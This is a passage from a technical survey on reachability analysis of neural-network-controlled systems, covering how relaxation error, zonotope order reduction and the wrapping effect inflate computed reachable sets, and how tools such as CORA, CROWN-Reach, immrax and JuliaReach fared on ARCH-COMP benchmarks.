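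The joint methods differ in how tightly they bound the network. Reach-SDP solves a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that takes more computation. Its error is one-eighth of Reach-LP's, but its runtime is about 2,500 times as long. Splitting the initial set into 16 cells gave Reach-LP a lower error and a shorter runtime than Reach-SDP without splitting.

Two features of the error measure make these errors look larger. The box around the samples can miss reachable states, so it may be smaller than the true set. The measure is also relative, and its denominator shrinks as the controller drives the true set toward a point. The ratio can therefore improve just because the true set grew. In the toy loop with ε = 0, the separately computed set is 84 times too wide after five steps, compared with 36 times for ε = 0.01, even though its excess half-width is smaller (1.40 instead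 of 1.56).

The comparison is useful because it holds the plant and the network fixed, but it is historical. Its two worst methods are baselines that represent earlier work, and current tools keep at least part of the link between state and control:

- Li and colleagues treat the whole loop f(x, π(x)) as one computation graph, so the bounding software handles the plant's equations and the network's layers together.
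- Akinwande and colleagues and *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) encode the network and an enclosure of the plant in one mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The same x appears in both parts.
- *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) converts CROWN's bounds into Taylor models and uses that form for the plant too. During each control period it treats u as an extra state variable with derivative zero, which holds the input constant without forgetting where it came from.

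Later results on the double integrator are much tighter. Jafarpour and colleagues used a slightly larger network, with layers of ten and five neurons, and an initial set of area 0.25. After five steps, their own method gave a set of area 0.0099 in 1.8 seconds, and Reach-LP with 16 cells gave 0.010 in 3.1 seconds. With less computation, the two methods gave 0.062 and 0.15, respectively. These areas are not directly comparable with the 2021 table, which reports relative errors for another network. But they suggest that, when every method keeps the link, the amount of splitting accounts for much of the remaining difference.

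### Links between one step and the next

A tool can keep the link between state and control within each step but still lose information between steps. In the double integrator, the old x₂ affects both the new x₁ and the new x₂, so the new values are related. If the tool stores them as a box, it loses that relation before the next step.

*Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024) contrasts two ways of computing reachable sets over several steps. Concrete reachability, the usual method, computes each set from the previous one, so spurious states carry over. Symbolic reachability bounds several copies of the loop at once and relates the state at step t directly to the initial state. Its bounds are much tighter over several steps, but each additional step enlarges the problem, and *Polyhedral Enclosures* identifies scalability as the main difficulty.

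*Closing the Loop* (2026) keeps linear bounds in terms of the initial state and every disturbance up to the current step, which preserves relations across time as well as between coordinates. For example, a disturbance at step 3 still has its own term at step 10, so its effects on different coordinates can cancel or add up as they would in the system itself.

However, linear bounds on a nonlinear function hold only over a stated range, so before computing the symbolic bounds, the method runs a concrete pass over the whole horizon to get the ranges it needs. If that pass produces very wide sets, the symbolic bounds must hold over very wide ranges, which makes them looser too.

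### Why a wider set loosens the bounds

If a ReLU neuron's input z lies in [l, u] and either l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron never switches between active and inactive, so a linear function describes it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable. Its kink then lies inside the range, so no single linear function matches it over the whole range.

The tightest linear upper bound is then the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has height u(z − l)/(u − l). To the left of zero the neuron's output is 0, so the gap below the chord is the chord's own height, which rises with z. To the right the output is z and the gap is −l(u − z)/(u − l), which falls. The gap is therefore largest at z = 0, where it equals

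−lu/(u − l).

For the lower bound, CROWN can use any line through the origin with slope between 0 and 1. If this line is parallel to the chord, the two bounds are −lu/(u − l) apart everywhere. No pair of linear bounds has a smaller maximum gap, because at z = 0 any upper bound is at least this high and any lower bound is at most zero.

For a neuron with input range [−r, r], the gap is r/2, so doubling the range doubles the error. If the range is centred on 1 instead, the gap is zero until the half-width r reaches 1, and then equals (r² − 1)/(2r), which is 0.42 at r = 1.5 and 0.75 at r = 2. Widening a set therefore increases the error of neurons that are already unstable and makes more neurons unstable.

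Limits on the control input add more kinks. If the actuator has a minimum and maximum output, Everett and colleagues append two ReLU layers to the network to enforce them. These layers reproduce the limits exactly for any single state, but the tool has to relax the added neurons too.

A tool can avoid the ReLU error by treating each unstable neuron as a choice between two linear pieces. Mixed-integer methods do this with a yes-or-no variable for each such neuron. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes with yes-or-no factors so that one object can represent a union of pieces. The exact description grows in proportion to the number of unstable neurons over all time steps, which depends on the initial set, the network and the horizon. To limit this growth, the method caps the number of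 yes-or-no factors and uses a looser enclosure, the triangle bounded by the chord and the two pieces of the ReLU. A wider set therefore makes an exact method use more time and memory, and past the cap it also makes the result less accurate.

Smooth activations have no kink, so their error shrinks faster as the input interval narrows. By Taylor's theorem, a smooth function on an interval of half-width r stays within Mr²/2 of its tangent at the centre, where M is the largest absolute value of its second derivative on the interval. For tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, M is at most 0.77. The error is at most about 0.0038 for r = 0.1 and 0.0154 for r = 0.2, so doubling the interval's width quadruples the error bound. For very wide intervals the formula overestimates the error, since tanh never leaves [−1, 1].

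The difference between linear and quadratic error also appears in general methods for bounding functions. Jafarpour and colleagues say that an enclosure has convergence rate p if its excess is at most proportional to the set's width raised to the power p. Evaluating a formula piece by piece with intervals has rate 1 in general, whereas methods that use bounds on derivatives have rate 2. Halving the set's width halves the limit on the excess at rate 1 and quarters it at rate 2, so the limit shrinks relative to the width only at rate 2.

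A better rate helps only while the set is small. On a nonlinear bicycle model with a network controller, Jafarpour and colleagues found that their joint method, which relies on bounds on the plant's derivatives, beat the face-by-face method over short horizons but deteriorated over longer ones. They attribute this to the derivative bounds loosening as the analysis proceeds. The joint method kept more information about the loop but was more sensitive to the width of its own sets. Intersecting the two results gave a tighter enclosure than either method alone.

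The bounds also loosen from layer to layer inside the network, because the range [l, u] at each neuron depends on the bounds for earlier layers. These ranges can come either from plain interval arithmetic, which is fast, or from CROWN itself (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023, *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*). In both cases, a smaller set of network inputs gives tighter bounds at the neurons and therefore on the output. A state set that is slightly too large can therefore widen the ranges in the first layer, then those in the second, and eventually the range of the control input.

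### A toy model of runaway growth

A simple recursion shows what can happen when the error depends on the width. Let

r(k+1) = a·r(k) + c·r(k)² + ε.

The first term is the true contraction of the loop, with 0 < a < 1. The second is a relaxation error that grows with the square of the half-width, as it would for a smooth network, and the third, ε, is the disturbance. The true half-width follows the same recursion without the second term. This model is illustrative, and no tool computes its sets this way.

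The computed set can level off only if some r satisfies r = ar + cr² + ε, or cr² − (1 − a)r + ε = 0. This quadratic equation has a real solution exactly when ε is at most

ε* = (1 − a)²/(4c).

Above this threshold, the half-width increases by at least ε − ε* at every step, so the computed set diverges, although the true one still converges to ε/(1 − a). With a = 0.8 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.01. Starting from r₀ = 0.05 with ε = 0.05, the half-widths are:

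| Control step | True | Computed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.122 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0.168 | 0.219 |
| 6 | 0.198 | 0.343 |
| 8 | 0.216 | 0.600 |
| 9 | 0.223 | 0.889 |
| 10 | 0.229 | 1.55 |
| 12 | 0.236 | 16.7 |
| limit | 0.250 | infinite |

The computed set is 30% too wide at step 4. Its half-width exceeds 1 by step 10 and grows more than tenfold over the next two steps.

The model has several other consequences.

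If the computed set starts small and levels off, its limit is at most twice the true limit, whatever the values of a and c. At ε = 0.01, the computed limit is 0.1 and the true limit is 0.05, but any larger disturbance makes the computed limit infinite.

The threshold is proportional to (1 − a)², so it falls quickly as the loop contracts more slowly. Moving from a = 0.8 to a = 0.9 doubles the true limit for a given disturbance but cuts the tolerable disturbance from 0.01 to 0.0025. The threshold is also inversely proportional to c, so training a network to have half the relaxation error doubles the disturbance that the analysis can handle.

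**Runaway growth can be slow to appear.** With ε = 0.011, just above the threshold, the computed half-width takes more than 80 steps to pass 1. It stays near 0.1 for most of that time because the contraction almost balances the other two terms there, so the loop would look stable in a 50-step analysis.

**A large initial set alone can make the computed set diverge.** With ε = 0, the computed set shrinks to a point if r₀ is below (1 − a)/c, which is 0.2 here, and diverges if r₀ is above it. The true set shrinks to a point in both cases. Splitting a large initial set can bring each cell below this limit.

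If a ReLU network's kinks lie at the point where the loop settles, the relaxation error is proportional to r, and the recursion becomes r(k+1) = (a + b)r(k) + ε for some b > 0. The computed set then diverges whenever a + b exceeds 1, however small the disturbance and the initial set are. If the kinks lie farther away, the error is zero until the set reaches them, so there is again a threshold on the sizes of the disturbance and the initial set.

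The model assumes c is constant, but in a real loop c varies from region to region. A network with bounded outputs also eventually saturates, which stops the relaxation error from growing. If the plant is stable on its own, the computed set may then level off at a large width. If the plant is unstable, the set can keep growing, because the bounds on the controller's output no longer give useful information about how it pushes the state back.

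### An explosion in four steps

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, give a small example of such growth. The plant is

dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁³, dx₂/dt = u,

and the network holds u constant during each control period. Both state variables start in [0.7, 0.9], and there is no disturbance. The tool is Polar, the predecessor of POLAR-Express. It encloses the network with a Taylor model, then does the same for the motion of the plant.

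For the first two steps, the computed sets stay fairly close to a simulation with 1,000 samples. Then the remainders grow:

| Remainder | Step 3 | Step 4 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ±0.98 | ±4.47 | 4.6-fold |
| Plant dynamics | ±0.17 | ±0.46 | 2.7-fold |

Polar analyzes the plant and the network jointly, which avoids the crude error of adding two separate ranges. But joint analysis can cancel only the part of the control input that the polynomial describes. The remainder has no link to the state, so it acts like an extra disturbance introduced by the tool. As the sets widen, more of the network's behaviour ends up in the remainder, and the analysis captures less of the controller's stabilizing effect.

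Tian and colleagues conclude that the overestimation comes mainly from the network. The network's remainder is larger and grows faster, which is consistent with this, but the two remainders are in different units. The network's remainder is an error in u, the rate at which x₂ changes, so its effect on x₂ is ±4.47 multiplied by the length of the control period. Each error also increases the other, because a looser enclosure of the plant gives the network a wider input set at the next step. Separating their contributions would require rerunning the example with one of the two enclosures made nearly exact.

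## How accumulated generators and repeated enclosure inflate the set

Every control step adds the disturbance and the network's relaxation error to the computed set, as well as the error in approximating the plant's motion if the plant is nonlinear. Zonotopes represent sums of independent terms exactly, but each addition lengthens the list of generators until the tool applies order reduction. The reduction creates excess width, which later steps can magnify.

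### What the list contains

In the running example, the initial square has two generators, and the disturbance at each step adds two more. After 20 steps the zonotope has 42 generators and still equals the true reachable set. With ε = 0, the zonotope never has more than two generators.

Other exact descriptions grow much faster. Le Guernic, Girard and Maler (2006), in *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs*, consider storing each set by its corners. In d dimensions, the set after n − 1 steps may have more than (2n)ᵈ⁻¹/√d corners. For 12 state variables and 50 steps, that is over 10²¹. A zonotope with 12 initial generators and 12 new ones per step would need 612 generators.

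A neural network can add many more. When a tool bounds a neuron between two parallel lines, the output equals a linear function of the input plus or minus half the gap. That half-gap becomes a new generator. Take a 12-state plant with 192 hidden neurons over 50 steps:

| Source | Per step | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Initial set | – | 12 |
| Disturbances | 12 | 600 |
| Network | up to 192 | up to 9,600 |

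The network can therefore contribute 16 times as many generators as the disturbances do, and the list could still reach 9,612 generators with no disturbance.

The total of 9,600 is an upper bound, because a ReLU neuron that never switches on its input range adds no generator, and generators that point in the same direction merge into one without loss. If a linear plant has a single control input, all 192 errors push the state along the same line, so the tool can replace them with one generator per step, or 50 in all. With three control inputs, the errors span at most three dimensions, and merging them usually loses some accuracy.

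In practice, tools cut the list of generators long before it reaches thousands. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) describes a simplified version of the usual procedure for a nonlinear plant: linearize the dynamics, map the zonotope, add the linearization error, then reduce the number of generators. Its experiments in CORA limit the zonotope's order, which is the number of generators divided by the number of state variables, to 20. For 12 state variables, this allows 240 generators. Generators from disturbances alone would first exceed this limit at step 20, but those from the network could exceed it at step 2.

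The length of the generator list hardly matters for a linear map. *Combining Zonotopes and Support Functions for Efficient Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems*, by Althoff and Frehse, gives a count of 2n²(k + 1) operations for mapping a zonotope with k generators in n dimensions. That is about 2.9 million for the full list of 10,212, which a laptop handles in milliseconds. Products take more computation because every generator multiplies every other. Squaring a state variable that depends on all 10,212 generators would produce about 52 million pairs.

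The list of generators grows exponentially when the plant's matrix is uncertain. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, study linear systems known only through noisy measurements. They describe all matrices consistent with the data by a central matrix plus γ matrix generators, one for each pair of a noise generator and a data point. Each step multiplies the number of generators in the state set by 1 + γ and then adds more. With two noise generators and 50 data points, γ is 100. Without a control input, a set that starts with two generators then has 304 after one step and 30,806 after two.

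### How order reduction works

Antoine Girard's method from 2005 is the usual baseline. To bring a zonotope in n dimensions down to order ρ, it takes four steps:

1. Score each generator by the sum of its components' absolute values minus the largest of them.
2. Keep the (ρ − 1)n generators with the highest scores.
3. Add up the absolute values of the remaining generators, one coordinate at a time. The totals are the half-widths of the smallest box that contains their sum.
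4. Replace those generators with n new ones, one along each axis, that span this box.

A generator parallel to an axis scores zero however long it is, because replacing it with its bounding box does not enlarge the set. Long diagonal generators score highest. Combastel's method works the same way but ranks generators by length.

Suppose a zonotope in the plane has six generators and the limit is order 2, so four may remain:

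| Generator | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | keep |
| (1, −1) | 1 | keep |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | box |
| (0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 | box |
| (0.1, 0) | 0 | box |
| (0, 0.1) | 0 | box |

The boxed generators add up to 0.6 in each coordinate, so the generators (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) replace them. The half-widths along the axes stay at 3.6 and 2.6, but the set becomes 11% and 17% wider along the two diagonals, and its area grows by 22%. A user who checks only the range of each state variable would miss this growth.

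### How later steps magnify the loss

The loss appears when the next step rotates the set. The corners of the box then point along an axis, so the next box has to be wider to enclose them. This is called the wrapping effect. Girard and Le Guernic explain in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems using Support Functions* that each enclosure adds points from which spurious trajectories start.

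Krsmanović and colleagues give a formula for the damage one step later. If the next step multiplies the state by M, boxing a generator g costs

‖ |M||g| ‖₁ − ‖Mg‖₁,

where the bars around M and g make every entry positive. The first term is the total half-width after the step if the tool boxed g beforehand, and the second is the total if it did not. In the running example, boxing (1, 0) costs nothing. Boxing (1, 1) costs 1.27, because the total comes to 2.55 instead of 1.27.

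Now suppose a tool stores only boxes, so that it encloses the set at every step. In the running example each turn multiplies the box's reach along the axes by √2, and the contraction by a tenth does not make up for this. The half-width follows

r(k+1) = 0.9√2·r(k) + ε ≈ 1.273·r(k) + ε.

| Control step | True, ε = 0.01 | Boxed, ε = 0.01 | Boxed, ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
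| 1 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.104 | 0.185 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.131 | 0.420 | 0.334 |
| 6 | 0.109 | 0.544 | 0.425 |
| 7 | 0.129 | 0.703 | 0.541 |
| 10 | 0.113 | 1.49 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 0.117 | 17.0 | 12.4 |

The computed set leaves the safe region, |xᵢ| ≤ 0.5, at step 6 with the disturbance and at step 7 without it. In the boxed recursion, the disturbance has the same effect as increasing the initial half-width from 0.100 to 0.137, apart from a small constant, so most of the growth comes from repeatedly boxing the initial set.

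Without a disturbance, the ratio of computed to true half-width doubles every two steps and reaches 1,024 at step 20. Le Guernic and colleagues warn that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, as it does in this loop, which is two-dimensional, exactly linear and stable.

Smaller time steps can inflate the computed set more. Suppose the tool divides each 45° turn into ten turns of 4.5°, with the same total contraction, and encloses the set in a box after each one. With no disturbance, the half-width then grows by a factor of 1.86 per 45° instead of 1.27, because the tool encloses the set ten times instead of once for the same true motion.

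The effect of boxing also depends on the rotation angle. If a map rotates the state by θ and shrinks it by a tenth, boxing the result multiplies the half-width by 0.9(|cos θ| + |sin θ|). Between 0° and 90°, this factor exceeds 1 for angles from about 7° to 83°.

Boxing less often can greatly reduce this inflation. Two steps of the running example rotate the set by 90°, which maps a box to another box. If the tool keeps the zonotope on odd steps and boxes it only on even steps, the half-widths at even steps are exact. With a disturbance, the half-widths at odd steps are somewhat too large, but the excess no longer compounds. For ε = 0.01, they approach 0.162, while the true limit is 0.120.

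Boxing every second step works only because two 45° turns make 90°. If each turn were 30°, it would still multiply the half-width by 1.106 each time. A neural loop usually has a different matrix at every step, so no fixed schedule would box the set only when it lines up with the axes.

Zonotopes avoid most of this wrapping because they rotate with the state. In the running example with ε = 0, a tool that stores zonotopes stays exact at every step because it never has to reduce the list of generators. Reduction begins only when new generators lengthen the list. Disturbances add generators in both linear and neural loops, but in a neural loop, relaxing the network and linearizing the plant add them too. Wrapping can therefore occur in a neural loop even without disturbances.

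### Keeping the disturbance sum apart

For linear systems whose matrix never changes, there is a way to bound the size of the description without compounding the loss. Antoine Girard, Colas Le Guernic and Oded Maler presented it in 2006. The true set after k steps is AᵏX₀ ⊕ S(k), where S(k) = W ⊕ AW ⊕ … ⊕ Aᵏ⁻¹W is the accumulated effect of the disturbances. The algorithm stores three sets:

- P(k) = AᵏX₀, the initial set carried forward,
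- V(k) = AᵏW, a single disturbance set carried forward, and
- S(k), the sum so far.

Each step multiplies P and V by A. It then updates the sum with the old V:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ V(k).

P and V keep the same number of generators, so the tool never needs to reduce them. S gains generators, and the tool may replace it with a bounding box. But the algorithm never multiplies S by A, so later steps don't magnify the width that boxing adds. The box around a Minkowski sum equals the sum of the boxes around its terms, so the half-widths along the axes remain exact.

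In the running example at step 20 with ε = 0.01, P contributes a half-width of 0.012 and the boxed S contributes 0.105, which add up to the true value of 0.117. Boxing the whole set at every step gave 17.0. Both methods use boxes, but only the second multiplies them by the matrix again.

*Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) uses the same separation for continuous-time linear systems. Its algorithm computes the effect of the initial set directly from the start and applies order reduction only to the accumulated effect of the inputs. The algorithm also tunes its own settings to keep the distance to the exact reachable set below a user-chosen limit.

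Girard and Le Guernic later replaced the zonotopes with support functions, which give the farthest extent of a set in a chosen direction. Their algorithm repeatedly multiplies the direction by the transpose of A, rather than moving the set forward, and adds up how far each disturbance set extends in the resulting direction. This generalizes the 1-norm calculation from the linear case to any convex sets. For a random 500-dimensional system over 100 steps, bounding a single output took 0.28 seconds, compared with 85.9 seconds for the 2006 algorithm. The advantage largely disappears when the user needs bounds in many directions. With 200 dimensions and 200 directions, the two algorithms took 11.1 and 11.4 seconds.

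### Why a neural loop breaks the separation

The update S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ AᵏW depends on the matrix being the same at every step. Suppose instead that step k uses the matrix Aₖ. The disturbance sums after two and three steps are then

S(2) = W ⊕ A₁W,
S(3) = W ⊕ A₂W ⊕ A₂A₁W.

With a constant matrix, S(3) contains both terms of S(2) plus a new one. With changing matrices, A₁W no longer appears on its own, and the only general update is S(3) = A₂S(2) ⊕ W, which requires the tool to multiply the old sum by the new matrix. If the tool has already enclosed that sum in a box, the matrix rotates the box and the wrapping effect returns. Girard and Le Guernic state that, for this reason, their algorithm does not extend to time-varying systems.

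The matrices change in a neural loop because the slope of the network's linear bounds and the linearization of a nonlinear plant both depend on where the current set lies and how wide it is. Althoff and Frehse say the usual approach to nonlinear systems is to add the linearization error as an uncertain input to a "constantly changing" linear model.

The tool could keep every term of the sum separate and multiply all of them by each new matrix. This avoids boxing, but the tool must again carry the full list of generators. Symbolic remainders are a compromise that leaves a limited number of past errors unboxed.

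Another obstacle would remain even if the matrices stayed constant. The algorithm can keep S separate because nothing else depends on it, but in a nonlinear loop, the relaxation error at the next step depends on the width of the whole set, including S. Excess width in a boxed S would therefore enlarge the next error term, which, unlike S, is multiplied by the later matrices.

The separation can still work for part of a neural loop's run. If the plant is linear and all states in the set lie in one linear region of a ReLU network, the loop has a constant matrix and a constant offset, so the 2006 algorithm applies until some state leaves that region.

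### How much different reductions lose

The choice of reduction method matters more when wrapping is unavoidable. Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, compared methods on random zonotopes, reducing each one to order 1 in a single step. The main alternatives to a box differ in the shape they fit around the generators:

- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds the main directions of the generators, rotates the coordinates to match, boxes the set there and rotates back.
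- **Line clustering** sorts the generators into n groups by direction and uses one representative direction from each group as an edge.
- **Exhaustive search** tries combinations of n existing generators as edges and keeps the one with the smallest volume.
- **Direct optimization** searches numerically for the n generators that enclose the set with the smallest volume.

The table gives the mean of the n-th root of the volume ratio, which is close to a typical ratio of widths. A value of 1 would mean no loss.

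| Method | 3 dimensions, order 2 | 6 dimensions, order 2 | 6 dimensions, order 6 | Time for last column (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1.65 | 2.11 | 1.67 | < 0.001 |
| PCA | 1.37 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 0.001 |
| Line clustering | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.47 | 0.18 |
| Direct optimization | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| Exhaustive search | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.45 | 556 |

Kopetzki and colleagues write that the box method gives one to two times the original volume in low dimensions. Their ratios are n-th roots of volume ratios, so that range describes growth in width rather than volume. In six dimensions, a ratio of 2.11 means a volume about 88 times as large.

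PCA is consistently better than a box and almost as fast, though its advantage shrinks when the original zonotope has many generators. In 60 dimensions, its ratio is 8% below the box's for zonotopes of order 10 but only 2% below for order 30. Random zonotopes with many generators are rounder, so rotating the box makes less difference. Line clustering is less reliable, and its worst ratio in the six-dimensional, order-6 test was 21.8.

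Reducing to order 1 is also the most severe case. *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) measured volume errors in a control problem with a pendulum and a wall. Girard's and Combastel's methods gave the same errors, with a mean of 0.673% and a maximum of 1.995%. The paper attributes these errors mainly to the geometry of the sets.

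The accuracy a method loses in a single reduction is a poor guide to how it performs when reductions are repeated. Krsmanović and colleagues ran five reduction methods in CORA on 11 scenarios with nonlinear plants and no neural controllers, at orders 3, 5, 10 and 20, for 44 runs per method. A run failed if the set exploded. Scott's method, one of the five, picks n generators as a basis and lengthens them until they cover the surplus ones. The table also gives the final size of one state variable in two scenarios (JET at order 3 and LALO-W05 at order 20).

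| Method | Runs completed | JET | LALO-W05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girard | 43 of 44 | failed | 0.0605 |
| Combastel | 39 of 44 | failed | 0.124 |
| PCA | 18 of 44 | 0.105 | failed |
| Scott | 9 of 44 | 0.0276 | failed |
| RAZeR | 44 of 44 | 0.159 | 0.0418 |

PCA beat the box in every one-off test above but failed in more than half of these runs. A likely reason is that Girard's box leaves the range of each state variable unchanged, while a rotated box immediately widens those ranges, which can increase the linearization error at the next step. According to Krsmanović and colleagues, Scott's method works well while the basis generators it lengthens are close to perpendicular. Over time the zonotope shears and the losses grow, whereas boxing removes the shear.

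RAZeR combines the two. For each surplus generator, it uses the next step's matrix to estimate whether boxing it or absorbing it into the basis will enlarge the set less. It matched or beat the best of the other four methods in 82% of cases and took about 10% longer on average. But in the ROBE scenario at order 3, its final set was 7.5 times as large as Combastel's.

Xie and Alanwar also adapt the reduction to the dynamics. They rotate the coordinates, apply Girard's method, and rotate back. They report volumes orders of magnitude smaller with about the same number of generators. In the running example, using boxes whose axes rotate with the state would prevent the explosive growth and give exact half-widths at every even step.

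An optimal reduction of the current set may not be optimal one step later. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) formulates reduction as minimizing an upper bound on the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between the original set and its enclosure. But the next matrix may stretch that gap in one direction and shrink it in another, and Le Guernic and colleagues point out that linear maps do not preserve such measures.

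Allowing more generators is often the simplest remedy. In LALO-W05, Girard's method gave a final size of 1.69 at order 3, 0.203 at order 5, 0.0924 at order 10 and 0.0605 at order 20. All these sets enclose the same true set, whose size is at most 0.0418 according to RAZeR's result, so at least 97% of the size at order 3 is excess. Going from order 3 to order 20 raised the runtime only from 38.4 to 42.9 seconds. In some other scenarios the order barely mattered. In BIO, for example, the final size fell only from 0.0187 to 0.0171.

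A neural controller can make this remedy require much more computation. In the 12-state example, order 51 would hold every initial and disturbance generator for 50 steps without reduction. If every neuron also added a generator that the tool could not merge, avoiding reduction would require order 851. At order 20, the tool would then have to box 216 of its 444 generators at every step from the third onward.

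## What the ARCH-COMP benchmarks and tool comparisons show

In the toy examples, computed sets exploded without any disturbance, and in ARCH-COMP, the same happens to mature tools on more realistic loops. The competition's category for neural network controllers has run every year since 2019, and Sasaki and colleagues published the latest results in July 2026. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server. The developers tuned their own settings and could skip benchmarks, so the results reflect expert use of each tool.

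In the table, TORA is a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight. VerticalCAS advises a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft, and CartPole balances a pole on a moving cart. A dash means that the developers submitted no result.

| Benchmark | Persistent disturbance | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | none | 50 | verified | verified | verified | verified |
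| TORA, ReLU controller | none | 20 | verified | verified | – | verified |
| TORA, sigmoid and tanh controllers | none | 10 | verified | verified | verified | verified |
| Unicycle | ±0.0001 | 50 | verified | verified | – | verified |
| VerticalCAS | pilot's choice | 10 | mixed | mixed | – | mixed |
| Single pendulum | none | 20 | verified | verified | falsified | verified |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | none | 20 | unknown | verified | – | verified |
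| Double pendulum, "more robust" | none | 20 | falsified | falsified | – | falsified |
| Airplane | none | 20 | falsified | falsified | – | falsified |
| Attitude control | none | 30 | verified | verified | conflicting | verified |
| Quadrotor | none | 50 | verified | verified | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | none | 40 | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| Navigation, two controllers | none | 30 | both verified | both verified | one verified | one verified |
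| CartPole | none | 500 | smaller set only | unknown | – | – |

On the single pendulum, immrax's result differs because the tool models the network as acting continuously. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as "falsified" in a table but describe it as verified in the text. CROWN-Reach's "unknown" result for CartPole appears under "Balancing", which seems to be the same benchmark.

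Five of the 68 verdicts in the developers' result tables are "unknown". All five are for benchmarks with no disturbance: two for docking and one each for the quadrotor, CartPole and the less robust double pendulum.

The airplane and the more robust double pendulum also have initial states from which they actually violate their specifications without a disturbance. JuliaReach starts each run from the highest allowed value of every state variable, and the airplane leaves its safe region within seven control periods and the pendulum within 18.

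### The only benchmark with an additive disturbance

The unicycle is a simple model of a car, with position (x₁, x₂), heading x₃ and speed x₄:

dx₁/dt = x₄ cos x₃, dx₂/dt = x₄ sin x₃,
dx₃/dt = u₂, dx₄/dt = u₁ + w.

The disturbance w lies between −0.0001 and 0.0001. Within 10 seconds, the car must reach a target region where |x₁| ≤ 0.6, |x₂| ≤ 0.2, |x₃| ≤ 0.06 and |x₄| ≤ 0.3.

A rough estimate that ignores feedback shows that w has little effect. Over the whole run, w changes the speed by at most 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001 and the position by at most ½ × 0.0001 × 10² = 0.005, which is 2.5% of the target's smaller half-width in position.

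The initial set matters more. The starting speed is uncertain by ±0.005, which alone could shift the position by 0.05 in 10 seconds, ten times as much as the disturbance. Feedback would normally reduce both shifts, since the network reacts to deviations in speed and position, but a badly tuned controller could amplify them.

CORA verifies the benchmark in 8.0 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 10.5 and JuliaReach in 7.1. The true final set therefore fits inside the target even with the disturbance. Simulated runs reach the target only at the last moment, which leaves little room for excess width in the computed sets. JuliaReach divides the initial set into 21 cells to get enough precision.

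JuliaReach treats w as constant, so its proof does not cover a w that changes during the run, although this hardly matters with such a small bound.

### Explosions without a disturbance

The quadrotor model has 12 state variables. The three position and three velocity variables each start within ±0.4, and the controller has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds. CORA verifies the full initial set in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also verifies it, but needs 1,024 cells and 3,466 seconds.

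JuliaReach cannot verify the full initial set, which has a half-width of 0.4, but it succeeds when the half-width is reduced to 0.004. Covering the full set with cells of that size would take 100⁶ (a trillion) cells, although JuliaReach may be able to handle larger cells.

Two other tools prove that the full set is safe, so JuliaReach must fail on it because its computed reachable sets are too wide. This may be because JuliaReach cuts off its Taylor expansion of the plant after the linear terms in the state, whereas CORA's polynomial zonotopes can represent curved sets. But the tools also differ in how they bound the network, and the competition doesn't test the effects of these two differences separately.

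In the CartPole benchmark, the cart's position and the pole's angle start within ±0.1. From 8 to 10 seconds, the position, the angle and the angular velocity must all stay within ±0.001, so the controller has to shrink the range of positions a hundredfold. CORA proves this only after reducing the initial set to 40% of its width in each of the four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. No tool has proved or refuted the specification for the full initial set.

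Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control updates make the analysis more conservative. The network acts every 0.02 seconds, so a tool must bound its output 500 times. If each step made the computed set 1% too wide and these errors compounded, the set would be 1.2 times its correct width after 20 steps, 1.6 times after 50 and 145 times after 500.

**Spacecraft docking.** The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches the docking point:

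speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

Sasaki and colleagues give two explanations for why this benchmark remains unsolved. In the section on CORA, they write that the reachable set "explodes over time", while in the closing assessment they blame the nonlinear specification. A nonlinear specification makes the final check harder but cannot make the set grow, because the tool computes the set without using the specification.

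The plant is linear and undisturbed, so the explosion most likely comes from the network, which has two layers of 256 neurons, and from repeatedly enclosing the set.

The specification does make the task harder in another way, because it leaves little slack at the start. The position coordinates begin between 70 and 106, and the velocity components between −0.28 and 0.28. At the closest corner, the distance is 99.0, so the speed limit is 0.403. The highest initial speed is 0.28√2 = 0.396, which is only 0.007 below that limit.

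A thrust of one newton changes a velocity component of this 12-kilogram spacecraft by 0.083 m/s in a one-second control period, more than ten times the margin. The tool's bounds therefore have to capture the direction of the controller's thrust at that corner. If the tool treats the thrust as independent of the state, even a fairly small range of possible thrusts can make it report a spurious violation in the first second.

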